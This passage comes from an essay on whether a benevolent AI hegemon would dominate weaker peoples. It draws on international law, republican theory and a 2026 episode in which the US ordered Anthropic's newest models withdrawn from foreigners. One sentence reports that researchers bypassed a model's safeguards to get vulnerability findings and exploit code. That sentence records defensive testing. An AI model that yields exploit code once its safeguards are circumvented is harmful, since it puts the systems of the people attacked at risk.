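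On all these accounts, a hegemon may offer other peoples medicine and advice that they are really free to refuse, but making decisions for them is objectionable. The self-determination objection is therefore weaker than the domination objection when a hegemon refrains from governing, and it becomes strong only when the hegemon begins to govern.

### When self-government has bad results

One reply is that self-government matters only for its results. Suppose the hegemon's health system would save 5,000 children a year in a country whose own government can't save them. Their parents may not care who runs the hospital, and it seems callous to let the children die so that other people can feel they made their own institutions.

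The hegemon could offer the system, and most governments would accept it. A government that refused might have a good reason, such as fear of dependence or a local problem that the hegemon's planners had missed. If it were just being stubborn, citizens in a democracy could vote it out.

Some refusals would still be foolish and lead to deaths. A government's refusal of help may kill people who voted against it and children who couldn't vote. This differs from the case of an adult who refuses a blood transfusion, which supporters of self-determination may use as a comparison, because the adult risks only his own life. The harm to others is a good reason to think other considerations can outweigh the right to self-determination, but it doesn't show that the right is worthless.

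Majorities also oppress minorities, and self-determination may make this easier. In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly condemned both colonial rule and attempts to break up countries. Nigeria became independent in 1960 within borders that Britain had drawn. When its eastern region tried to secede as Biafra in 1967, the federal government fought to keep it, and a huge number of people starved. A benevolent hegemon might have prevented that war.

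Stilz's account suggests that some minorities need more self-government, because a group that feels persistently alienated from its state has the same interest that colonial subjects had. She thinks this interest may support autonomy for indigenous peoples, or greater independence for Scotland or Quebec. A minority facing an army needs more immediate help, which perhaps only a hegemon can give. That need may justify stopping a massacre, but not running the schools of a people that treats its minorities decently. Mill's warning also applies, since the groups that most need protection may be the ones the hegemon hears from least.

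### Consent when refusal is costly

A people might choose to live under a stronger state's protection, and that choice could itself be an act of self-determination. The day after passing Resolution 1514, the General Assembly accepted free association with another state as one way for a territory to become self-governing. The people had to choose it through an informed and democratic process and remain free to change their status later.

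The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau have agreements of this kind with the United States, which administered them for the United Nations after the Second World War. The compacts of free association with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia took effect in 1986, and Palau's in 1994. All three are independent and belong to the United Nations. The United States is responsible for their defence and may keep other countries' forces out. After consulting them, it can also require them to refrain from anything it decides is incompatible with this role. In return they receive money and services, and their citizens can live and work in the United States without a visa.

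Voters in all three countries approved the compacts, but refusing would have been expensive. After four decades of American administration, the islands depended heavily on American money. The United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and the compact there included a settlement of the islanders' compensation claims. Palau's constitution required 75% of voters to approve anything that would allow nuclear weapons into the country. The compact won a majority in several votes from 1983 onwards but never reached 75%. Palauans then changed the constitution so that a simple majority was enough, and 68% voted for the compact in 1993. Repeating a vote until it passes is troubling, but so is a rule that would have let a quarter of the voters block the rest for ever.

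Consent can be valid even if refusing would have very bad consequences. A patient who will die without an operation can consent to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness and isn't threatening to make it worse. But a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop has not validly consented. It matters who is responsible for the consequences of refusing. The compacts are a mixed case by this standard. The United States didn't make the islands small and remote, but it had governed them for decades and contaminated some of them.

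The weaker party also has to know what it is agreeing to. Ypi's example is the Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty over New Zealand, but in the Māori text they gave up only "government" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. Ypi also mentions treaties that Europeans made with peoples who had come to depend on European guns or alcohol. AI could create a similar dependence. If a country's hospitals had relied on the hegemon's models for ten years, its government would find it very hard to walk away from talks about the terms of supply.

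People also need to be able to withdraw their consent, especially since an agreement binds people born after the vote. The Pacific states can end their compacts, but they could lose money and visa-free access, and separate agreements may let the United States keep other countries' forces out even afterwards. They have some bargaining power because the United States worries that China will make them a better offer. In 2024 Congress approved about $7 billion in new funding for them over twenty years.

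Under AI hegemony, no rival could make such an offer, and the hegemon would largely control what happened to countries that refused. It might promise that they would lose nothing except its gifts, and that any people could leave later. If it kept both promises, a people that chose its protection would have little reason to object on grounds of self-determination. But nobody could make the hegemon keep its promises, so its protection would still involve domination, just as a slave who freely agrees to serve a kind master is still in that master's power. One people also cannot consent for another. If Palau accepted the hegemon's protection and Kiribati refused it, the hegemon would still have the same power over both.

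## Equal sovereignty in law and unequal power in AI

Under the principle of sovereign equality, international law gives all states the same legal standing, however unequal their power. Palau and Kiribati would therefore have the same standing as the hegemon, whether or not they accepted its protection. If this principle protected weak states well enough, they would not live at the hegemon's discretion, and the objection from domination would fail. That depends on which uses of power the law forbids and whether anyone could enforce it against the strongest state.

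### What sovereign equality requires

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel derived the equality of nations from the equality of the people who make them up. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant," he wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. He concluded that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other. He also thought each nation must judge for itself what its conscience requires. If it judges badly, other nations may not force it to do better unless it has violated their rights. A benevolent hegemon that forced Portugal to adopt a better health service would break this rule.

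*The Republican Foundations of International Law* (Sellers, 2008) traces the same comparison between persons and states into the UN Charter of 1945, whose preamble affirms the equal rights of "nations large and small". Article 2 of the Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. The fullest statement of this principle is the *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Under it, states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences, and each may freely choose its own political and economic system.

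Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, and a treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. But equal sovereignty does not make states equally rich or strong. During the drafting of the 1970 Declaration, developing countries wanted it to address these inequalities too. They tried to include a right to dispose freely of their national wealth and natural resources, but failed.

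### The ban on coercive intervention

The main case on what powerful states may do to weak ones is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), usually known as *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, who were fighting to overthrow Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also attacked Nicaraguan oil installations and had mines laid in the country's ports. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. When the Court ruled in November that it did, the United States stopped taking part, and the case continued without it. In 1985 the United States also withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

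The International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful when it coerces a state over something the state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The judges found, by twelve votes to three, that American support for the contras was such an intervention. They also found that the United States had illegally used force.

The United States said it was defending El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The Court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack and so doesn't justify a war in self-defence. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented because he thought Nicaragua had helped the rebels so much that its help amounted to an attack.

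Some of the Court's other findings matter more for a well-meaning hegemon. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of violating human rights and becoming a communist dictatorship. The Court held that no state may intervene in another because of its ideology, and that force is not an appropriate way to protect human rights. It also quoted its 1949 judgment in a dispute between Britain and Albania, where it had warned that a right of intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Humanitarian aid is lawful, but only if the giver offers it to everyone in need. A hegemon could therefore give free vaccines to all Nicaraguans, but not only to supporters of the party it preferred.

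Appelbaum and Wippman (1986), in *Nicaragua v. US*, called the Court's decision a definitive ruling that no state, however powerful, may use armed force to change another's political structure. Both had worked on Nicaragua's case, but their description of the ruling is fair. UN members must obey the Court's judgments in their own cases, and if one refuses, the other side can go to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The Court had also ruled that Nicaragua was owed compensation, but in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the case before the Court had set the amount.

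### Superior power without a threat

If the United States had fully obeyed the International Court of Justice's judgment, it would still have had a great deal of lawful power over Nicaragua. It had held military exercises in Honduras, near the Nicaraguan border, and the court was not satisfied that these amounted to a threat of force. It had also stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and finally banned all trade with it. The court did not regard any of this as unlawful intervention.

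The trade ban did break a treaty of friendship and commerce the two countries had signed in 1956. But either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, and the United States gave notice on the day it announced the ban. Without such a treaty, a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes. The judges could have been stricter, since the UN General Assembly had recalled in the 1970 Declaration that states must refrain from economic coercion aimed at another's political independence. They did not explain why the trade ban didn't count as such coercion.

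The United States had also complained that Nicaragua was building too large an army. The Court replied that the only limits on a state's weapons are those the state has accepted. This rule protected Nicaragua, the weaker side, in 1986, but it applies to every state, so it would also protect a hegemon.

The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on unused power in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. Some governments argued that possessing nuclear weapons is itself an illegal threat. The Court agreed that possession may suggest that a state is prepared to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if others believe it would. But it held that this is an illegal threat only if the intended use would be illegal. A state may not threaten force to take territory or to make another country change its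 economic policy, but being ready to use force only in lawful self-defence is not an illegal threat.

A benevolent hegemon would easily pass this test, which doesn't take into account what the hegemon could do if it changed its mind. The 1970 Declaration also condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation", but, like Resolution 1514, it was aimed mainly at colonial rule. It would be a stretch to read those words as a ban on being much stronger than everyone else.

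For an AI hegemon, the legal and republican views would differ roughly as follows.

| What the hegemon does | In international law | In republican theory |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down a country's power grid until its parliament repeals a law | Unlawful coercion, and perhaps a use of force | Interference |
| Stops supplying AI services because of that law | Usually lawful, unless a treaty forbids it | Interference |
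| Misleads the country's voters with personalised propaganda | Disputed, because deceiving people may not count as coercion | Interference |
| Reads the cabinet's messages | No general ban on spying | Not interference in itself, but it makes interference easier |
| Could do all of these things but does none of them | Lawful | Domination |

The law can also forbid states from possessing something. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons outright, though only for the states that join them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a similar treaty on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty limiting how much AI power one state could have would face the same difficulty, since the state it was meant to limit would have to agree to it.

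### Legalised hegemony

The law sometimes gives strong states more rights than weak ones. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson calls this "legalised hegemony", an arrangement in which a small group of great powers has special rights and duties that other states recognise, while its members treat one another roughly as equals. He traces it from the Congress of Vienna in 1815, where the victors over Napoleon settled Europe's affairs largely among themselves, to the founding of the United Nations.

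The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto its decisions, and amending the Charter to remove the veto requires their agreement. Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Tom Connally, a Texas senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy in front of them. They accepted the veto because they preferred an unequal organisation to none.

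The same five states have another privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets them keep their nuclear weapons while every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The Court held unanimously in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that there is a duty to bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

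Gerry Simpson distinguishes several kinds of sovereign equality, which helps to explain how such privileges can coexist with the principle. States may be equal before a court, in making the law, or in their right to exist under whatever government they choose. The veto mainly affects equality in making the law. Kiribati can still sue a permanent member that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but it has far less say than that member in what the Security Council requires of everyone.

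An AI hegemon might ask for a similar position, with recognised duties to keep the peace and share medicine. This could make its power lawful, but other states would still be unable to check it. Gerry Simpson's examples also involve several great powers, which can restrain one another to some extent. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could veto Security Council resolutions that the United States wanted and threaten retaliation. An AI hegemon would have no equals, so legal recognition would give other states even less protection than the arrangements he describes.

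### How unequally states share AI

Computing power for AI is much more concentrated than most other kinds of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are approximate. For comparison, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the American share of world military spending in 2024 at 37%, and the United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output.

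Investment is even more lopsided. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures probably exaggerate the American lead over China, because they leave out government money, which China relies on more. The same report counted 40 notable new AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. The count doesn't measure quality, and rival models may trail the American ones by only a few months.

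In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported an Oxford University count that found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. A data centre in Brazil may therefore give Brazil less control than its location suggests if the company that runs it has to obey orders from the US government.

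A few smaller countries have something that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Yet the Netherlands has used this power partly as the United States wished. In 2019, after American officials lobbied the Dutch government, it stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. The Dutch had the legal right to refuse, and they may have had their own reasons for agreeing. It is hard to tell from the decision alone how freely they made it.

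### Can equal standing become empty?

One reason to think it can is that early writers on international law did not expect legal equality alone to protect anyone. Vattel held that a neighbour's growing power is not in itself a reason to attack it, but he approved of alliances to keep any one state from being able to dictate to the rest. In 1905 the jurist Lassa Oppenheim went further, writing in *International Law* that the law of nations can exist only if states keep one another in check. Otherwise, he wrote, "an over-powerful State will naturally try to act according to discretion". A benevolent hegemon might obey the law anyway, but only because it chose to, like the kind master.

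Great inequality also affects how states make the law. Sellers argues that international law deserves obedience because free deliberation among equals is the best way to discover the common good. At a conference on AI safety, a hegemon and Kenya would each have one vote. But if the hegemon could punish Kenya for voting against it, Kenya's vote would be weak evidence of what Kenyans wanted. The law only partly protects states from such coercion. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the illegal threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but they settled for a separate declaration that condemns such pressure without making the resulting treaties void.

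However, weak states have mostly survived since the law forbade conquest. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states often disappeared by conquest between 1816 and 1945 but hardly ever did so afterwards. She credits a norm against conquest, though nuclear weapons and American power may explain some of the change. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. Kuwait's legal standing helped it find defenders, but it still needed them, and nobody could have defended it if the hegemon had been the invader.

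Equal standing also lets small states raise matters that large ones would prefer to ignore. Vanuatu, which has about 330,000 people, led a campaign to get the International Court's opinion on climate change. In July 2025 the judges unanimously held that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The Marshall Islands was less successful when it tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. The cases could proceed only against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three, holding that there had been no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued. The president's casting vote decided the British case.

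A benevolent hegemon would probably take such proceedings more seriously than a tyrant would. If it wanted to respect other peoples, the law would help it identify which decisions were theirs to make, and a judgment against it might change its policy. Legal standing would therefore be useful to weak states even under AI hegemony, but only while the hegemon was willing to listen.

Standing can also matter after a powerful state has declined. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, but the United States and many other countries never recognised the annexation, and Baltic diplomats kept working in Washington for half a century. Non-recognition did almost nothing to protect people there from Soviet rule, but when that rule collapsed in 1991, the three countries could claim to be restoring their old states instead of founding new ones, and other governments quickly accepted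 the claim. Peoples under an AI hegemon would likewise have good reason to keep their seats at the United Nations, even if their votes could not restrain it for now.

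## The American withdrawal of frontier models in June 2026

International law usually lets a state stop its companies from supplying AI to other countries. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to deny every foreigner, including citizens of America's closest allies, access to the company's two newest models. The order lasted 18 days. The United States was far from being an AI hegemon, but the episode is a real test case for the idea that power over AI can be power over other peoples.

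### From Project Glasswing to the shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from general release. Project Glasswing, as the scheme was called, let these organisations fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the scheme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. The European Union was offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

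On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying system, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

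On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all of them American. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The government also asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that the model would go first to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman also said this was not how OpenAI wanted to release models in the long run. The government dropped these limits in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

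### The government's reasons and its legal power

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Dario Amodei. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if he named a danger without explaining why he thought these models posed it.

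Anthropic gave a fuller explanation after the order ended. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, saying that if you keep describing your product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

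Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence to export something. It has often done this for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Export control experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, because companies generally don't export their models. Customers use them remotely, and the regulations don't control remote access.

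The government did not publish the order. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the evidence behind it, the criteria for lifting it and the name of the person who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

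The power was therefore loosely checked even within the United States, though Congress could demand answers and Anthropic could have gone to court. Foreigners had less protection. None of the twelve questions in the members' letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is about the order's effects on people abroad, which is unsurprising, since people abroad don't vote for Congress.

### Did the order take anything away?

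Someone could argue that the withdrawal of Fable 5 took nothing from foreigners that was theirs. Americans built the model, foreigners had been able to use it for three days, and nobody had promised that they could keep using it. In the same way, a neighbour who stops lending you his ladder may annoy you, but he has taken nothing of yours. Kolodny's view of interference, as Pettit reports it in *Domination and Subordination*, supports this argument. On that view, interference either invades someone's body or property or leaves their choices worse than they are entitled to. The French could then complain only if they were entitled to Fable 5, and it is hard to see why they would be.

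The comparison with the ladder is imperfect because the US government was not the supplier. It stopped Anthropic from selling to foreign customers when both sides wanted the sale. But states routinely control exports, and few people think a country wrongs foreigners when it forbids its companies to sell them missiles. A defender of the order can argue that nobody is entitled to buy what the seller's government has good reason to keep at home.

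Under Pettit's own definition, knowingly removing an option is interference, whether or not anyone was entitled to that option. On the morning of 12 June, a programmer in Denmark could ask Fable 5 to check her code. By the next day she could not, because the US government had acted to stop people like her from using it. This was interference, and it was also domination of that choice, because neither she nor the Danish government had any control over the power the US government used.

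This doesn't prove much, because many trivial choices are dominated in the same sense. Pettit distinguishes the domination of a choice from the domination of a person, which occurs when the power extends to the person's basic liberties. He allows that these liberties change with technology, so access to AI might one day matter to them. Similarly, a people would be dominated if the power extended to its sovereign liberties. A people can decide for itself how to run its hospitals, but it can't use a particular American model without an American company's help, so using that model is not a sovereign liberty. Denmark would therefore have a serious complaint only if control over the model gave the United States control over matters like how Danish hospitals are run.

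### When an offer becomes a hold

Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* helps explain how this could happen. He holds that whether someone has made your choices worse depends on what you could otherwise have expected. An ordinary offer that you can refuse is not interference. But a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell a patient an urgently needed medicine does interfere with the patient. So does a pharmacist who will sell it only at an extortionate price, because he exploits the patient's need.

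Suppose a group of Portuguese hospitals buys an American model to sort referrals and schedule operations. In the first year the hospitals keep their booking clerks, so if the model disappears, the clerks take over and the hospitals are back where they started. After five years the clerks have found other jobs, and nobody on the staff knows how to schedule operations without the model. If it disappears now, patients will be worse off than if the hospitals had never bought it. The hospitals could easily have turned the model down at the start, but they can't now choose to stop depending on it.

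The US government could exploit this by threatening to cut the hospitals off unless Portugal dropped a tax on American software, or Portugal's finance minister might drop the tax without waiting for a threat. In either case, control over a model would give the US power over Portuguese taxes, and setting its own taxes is clearly one of a state's sovereign liberties.

One reply is that the hospitals brought this on themselves and should have kept a second supplier. That is good advice for guarding against a single company that raises its prices, but the limits on GPT-5.6 show why it might not protect them against a government. If a hospital had tried to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's in late June, the same government would have decided whether it could use either. To be safe, it would have needed a supplier outside American control or a model running on its own machines.

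Very little of this happened in June 2026. Nobody can come to depend on a model in three days, and none of the reports mentions the United States demanding that another government change its policy in return for access. Someone who believed that the flaw in Fable 5 was serious could also say that the United States, unlike Pettit's pharmacist, had a good reason to refuse. The order is therefore better evidence that the power exists than that anyone has exploited it.

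American sanctions have already had a more personal effect on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States has sanctioned him since 2025 over his work as a judge, and according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), he can no longer use American digital services. Any other judge who uses American email now has a reason to consider how the US government might react before ruling on a case that matters to it.

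### What the allies did

The G7 leaders met in France a few days after the shutdown. Andrea Renda, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies might lose value if access to their products could be switched on and off. He also promised more money for French AI and discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" keep access to the best models.

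Macron said all this at a summit President Trump was attending, so France passed Pettit's straight-talk test fairly comfortably. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was gentler, blaming the situation on over-reliance and saying that nobody had done anything wrong. He may well have believed it, but a prime minister afraid of offending Washington might have said the same.

After the order ended, the European Commission said it looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos. European officials were also in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on technology. A Commission spokesperson said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips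 and minerals, perhaps because it was in their interest anyway. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to be included in the process, so that the rules would not be "something that gets imposed".

Others looked for ways to depend less on America. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions a group of British companies that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and predicts that more countries will turn to models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese. The order was not the only cause of this shift, since the European Commission had announced plans for home-grown AI before the shutdown.

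Some of these efforts may not help. Researchers at Stanford University have found that products sold as "sovereign AI" often deepen a country's reliance on foreign suppliers. A government may, for example, pay for a data centre on its own soil and fill it with foreign chips that run a foreign company's model. The data stay in the country, but the system still needs the foreign company's permission to run. The French AI and Digital Council similarly argues that hosting American services in France might help in negotiations but would not stop the United States from switching them off.

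The United States also tightened its control over chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been using such data centres abroad to get round the ban on importing the chips. The rule targets China but also affects the countries that host the data centres. A Malaysian company that wants both advanced chips and large Chinese customers now needs American permission, even if Malaysia has no objection. The rule could also slow the development of Chinese models, the main alternative for countries that don't want to rely on American ones, though those countries would keep any copies they had already downloaded.

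### What lifting the order changed

When Lutnick withdrew the order, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" for the two models. The Commerce Department kept the power to restrict access again whenever it saw fit. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes this as a continuing risk for Anthropic's investors, and its foreign customers face the same risk.

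Republican theorists would say that lifting the order ended the interference but not the domination, just as Parliament remained the colonists' master after it repealed the Stamp Act. Foreigners can use Fable 5 again because the US government lets them. Carter would focus on how likely the government is to issue such an order again. Before June, most people would have put the chance very low, because no government had used these powers against an AI model. The quick reversal might reassure them a little. However, Chatham House sees the frequent policy changes themselves as a problem, because nobody can predict the next one.

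Anthropic has promised to give American officials early access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious flaws in its safeguards. This may make sudden orders less likely, but it gives foreign governments no say and increases the US government's influence over which models anyone gets.

A better process would help foreigners more. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. RUSI points to the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when officials may demand access to a model for testing. Clear American rules of this kind might satisfy Lovett, but Pettit would also want foreigners to have some control over them, which is roughly what the Emirati official asked for.

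### How far this was from hegemony

An AI hegemon could interfere with other peoples with little harm to itself. The United States, by contrast, could not keep Fable 5 from foreigners without also taking it away from Americans, and this hurt one of the country's most valuable companies as the company was preparing to go public. American security experts and members of Congress objected within a week. After two weeks, the government had begun to back down.

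Foreigners also had other options. They could still use Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the EU had access to a version of GPT-5.5 made for cybersecurity. China's Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the Commerce Department. France had its own AI companies, and its president could complain to Trump in person. The episode showed that countries like France were only partly dependent on the United States, which is not enough for the objection to benevolent hegemony to apply.

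Poorer countries were in a weaker position. Kenya joined some of the G7 discussions as a guest, but it could not threaten to build a rival to Fable 5. If its ministries come to rely on American models as heavily as the imaginary Portuguese hospitals do, the United States will have lopsided power over Kenya. How soon that happens depends partly on the number of good models. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. If some of those companies are outside the United States and let customers download their models, an order like Lutnick's will matter much less.

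## The reply that the present order already involves tolerable domination

Kenya already depends on foreign governments in ways unrelated to AI. It owes much of its foreign debt in dollars. It has borrowed repeatedly from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has the most votes, and it could not stop a nuclear-armed state from destroying Nairobi. Few people consider this one of the gravest injustices of our time, so a defender of benevolent AI hegemony can reply that some domination is tolerable.

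1. Weak states already live under the unchecked power of nuclear-armed states, the country that issues the dominant currency and a few large lenders.
2. This is not a grave wrong.
3. AI hegemony would differ from it only in degree.
4. So benevolent AI hegemony would not be a grave wrong either.

The strength of this reply depends on why we tolerate the present order. We might think that it wrongs nobody, that it wrongs weak peoples but peace and trade outweigh the wrong, or that it wrongs them but nobody knows how to end it without causing something worse. Only the first view directly supports the conclusion that AI hegemony would be tolerable too. On the second view, an AI hegemon would have to bring enough benefits of its own to outweigh what may be a larger wrong. On the third, our inability to remedy the existing wrong doesn't justify adding a new one that people can still prevent.

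### How much unchecked power there is now

France could destroy Dublin with nuclear missiles, and Ireland could not prevent this or retaliate in kind. On Pettit's account the Irish are to that extent in France's power, however unlikely a French attack is. But France can't use its missiles to make Ireland raise its corporation tax, because nobody would believe the threat. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear states have been no better than other states at forcing concessions with threats. In 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands despite knowing that Britain had them.

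*A Leap into Darkness* (Smith 2013) uses a definition of domination that requires the stronger party to be able to coerce the weaker one with few or no bad consequences for itself. Even an attacker that feared no retaliation would face serious consequences for using nuclear weapons: condemnation, fallout and perhaps new nuclear-armed enemies. Nuclear weapons therefore enable their owners to destroy other peoples but give them little control over how those peoples live.

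The case that nuclear deterrence is a form of domination is stronger for bystanders. A war between the United States and Russia could starve people in Brazil, who vote in neither country. Neither government would be aiming at Brazilians, but both know that smoke from the war could damage harvests, and Pettit's definition of interference requires only that they know. Deterrence makes the war less likely but gives Brazilians no control over whether it happens.

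Nuclear states get more everyday influence from protecting other countries than from threatening them. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could have supplied it with plutonium for bombs. The United States warned South Korea that their alliance was at stake, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

Power over money affects ordinary politics more deeply. Panama uses the dollar as its currency. In 1988 the United States tried to force out Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, by freezing Panamanian funds in American banks and blocking payments to his government. Panama's banks closed for weeks, and the economy shrank by more than a tenth that year. Noriega still stayed in power until December 1989, when more than 20,000 American troops invaded. Twenty-three of them died, along with several hundred Panamanians.

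Lenders can also overrule voters. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms that European lenders and the IMF had set for a rescue. Eight days later the Greek government accepted terms that were at least as harsh, because its banks had almost run out of cash. The lenders could reply that Greece was asking for their money and that they had to answer to their own voters.

Weak states do live under several kinds of unchecked power, but different governments and institutions hold it. Even the strongest of them, the United States, needed almost two years and an invasion to remove Manuel Noriega from power in Panama, a country that used the US dollar.

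### Whether weaker states accept it

The political scientist David Lake gives the best reason to think that a hierarchy of states may wrong nobody. In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), he argues that a dominant state can have real authority over others, as a government has over its citizens. Such a state provides order, meaning protection from violence, secure property and kept promises. In return, the subordinate state's citizens comply with some of the dominant state's demands and regard them as legitimate. This authority can be partial. A country may accept its protector's right to forbid other alliances but not a right to order it to fight. Lake contrasts authority with domination, and holds that the ruled confer authority and can withdraw it.

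In an earlier article, Lake summed up the attraction of this bargain as "subordination pays". He had found that states under American hierarchy spend significantly less of their income on defence. They also trade more, and the United States is more likely to help them in a crisis. But these states tend to follow it into wars in which they have no stake, as nearly all Latin American countries did in both world wars.

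Lake's evidence makes it hard to tell how willing the weaker states were. He counts a country as more subordinate the more American troops it has per inhabitant, and the fewer allies it has that are not also America's allies. If the country puts up with this, he takes it as a sign that people there regard American influence as legitimate. By this measure Panama was the most subordinate state in the world in 1995, six years after the United States invaded it. Many Panamanians had been glad to see Noriega go and may have been happy with the troops. But Panama would have had the same score if its people had simply seen no point in resisting.

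A state that withdraws consent can also be punished. After Cuba rejected American leadership, the Organization of American States voted in 1964 to ban all trade with Cuba except in food and medicine. Lake argues that this support from Cuba's neighbours helped make the punishment legitimate. But Colombia could not consent on Cuba's behalf, any more than Palau could on Kiribati's.

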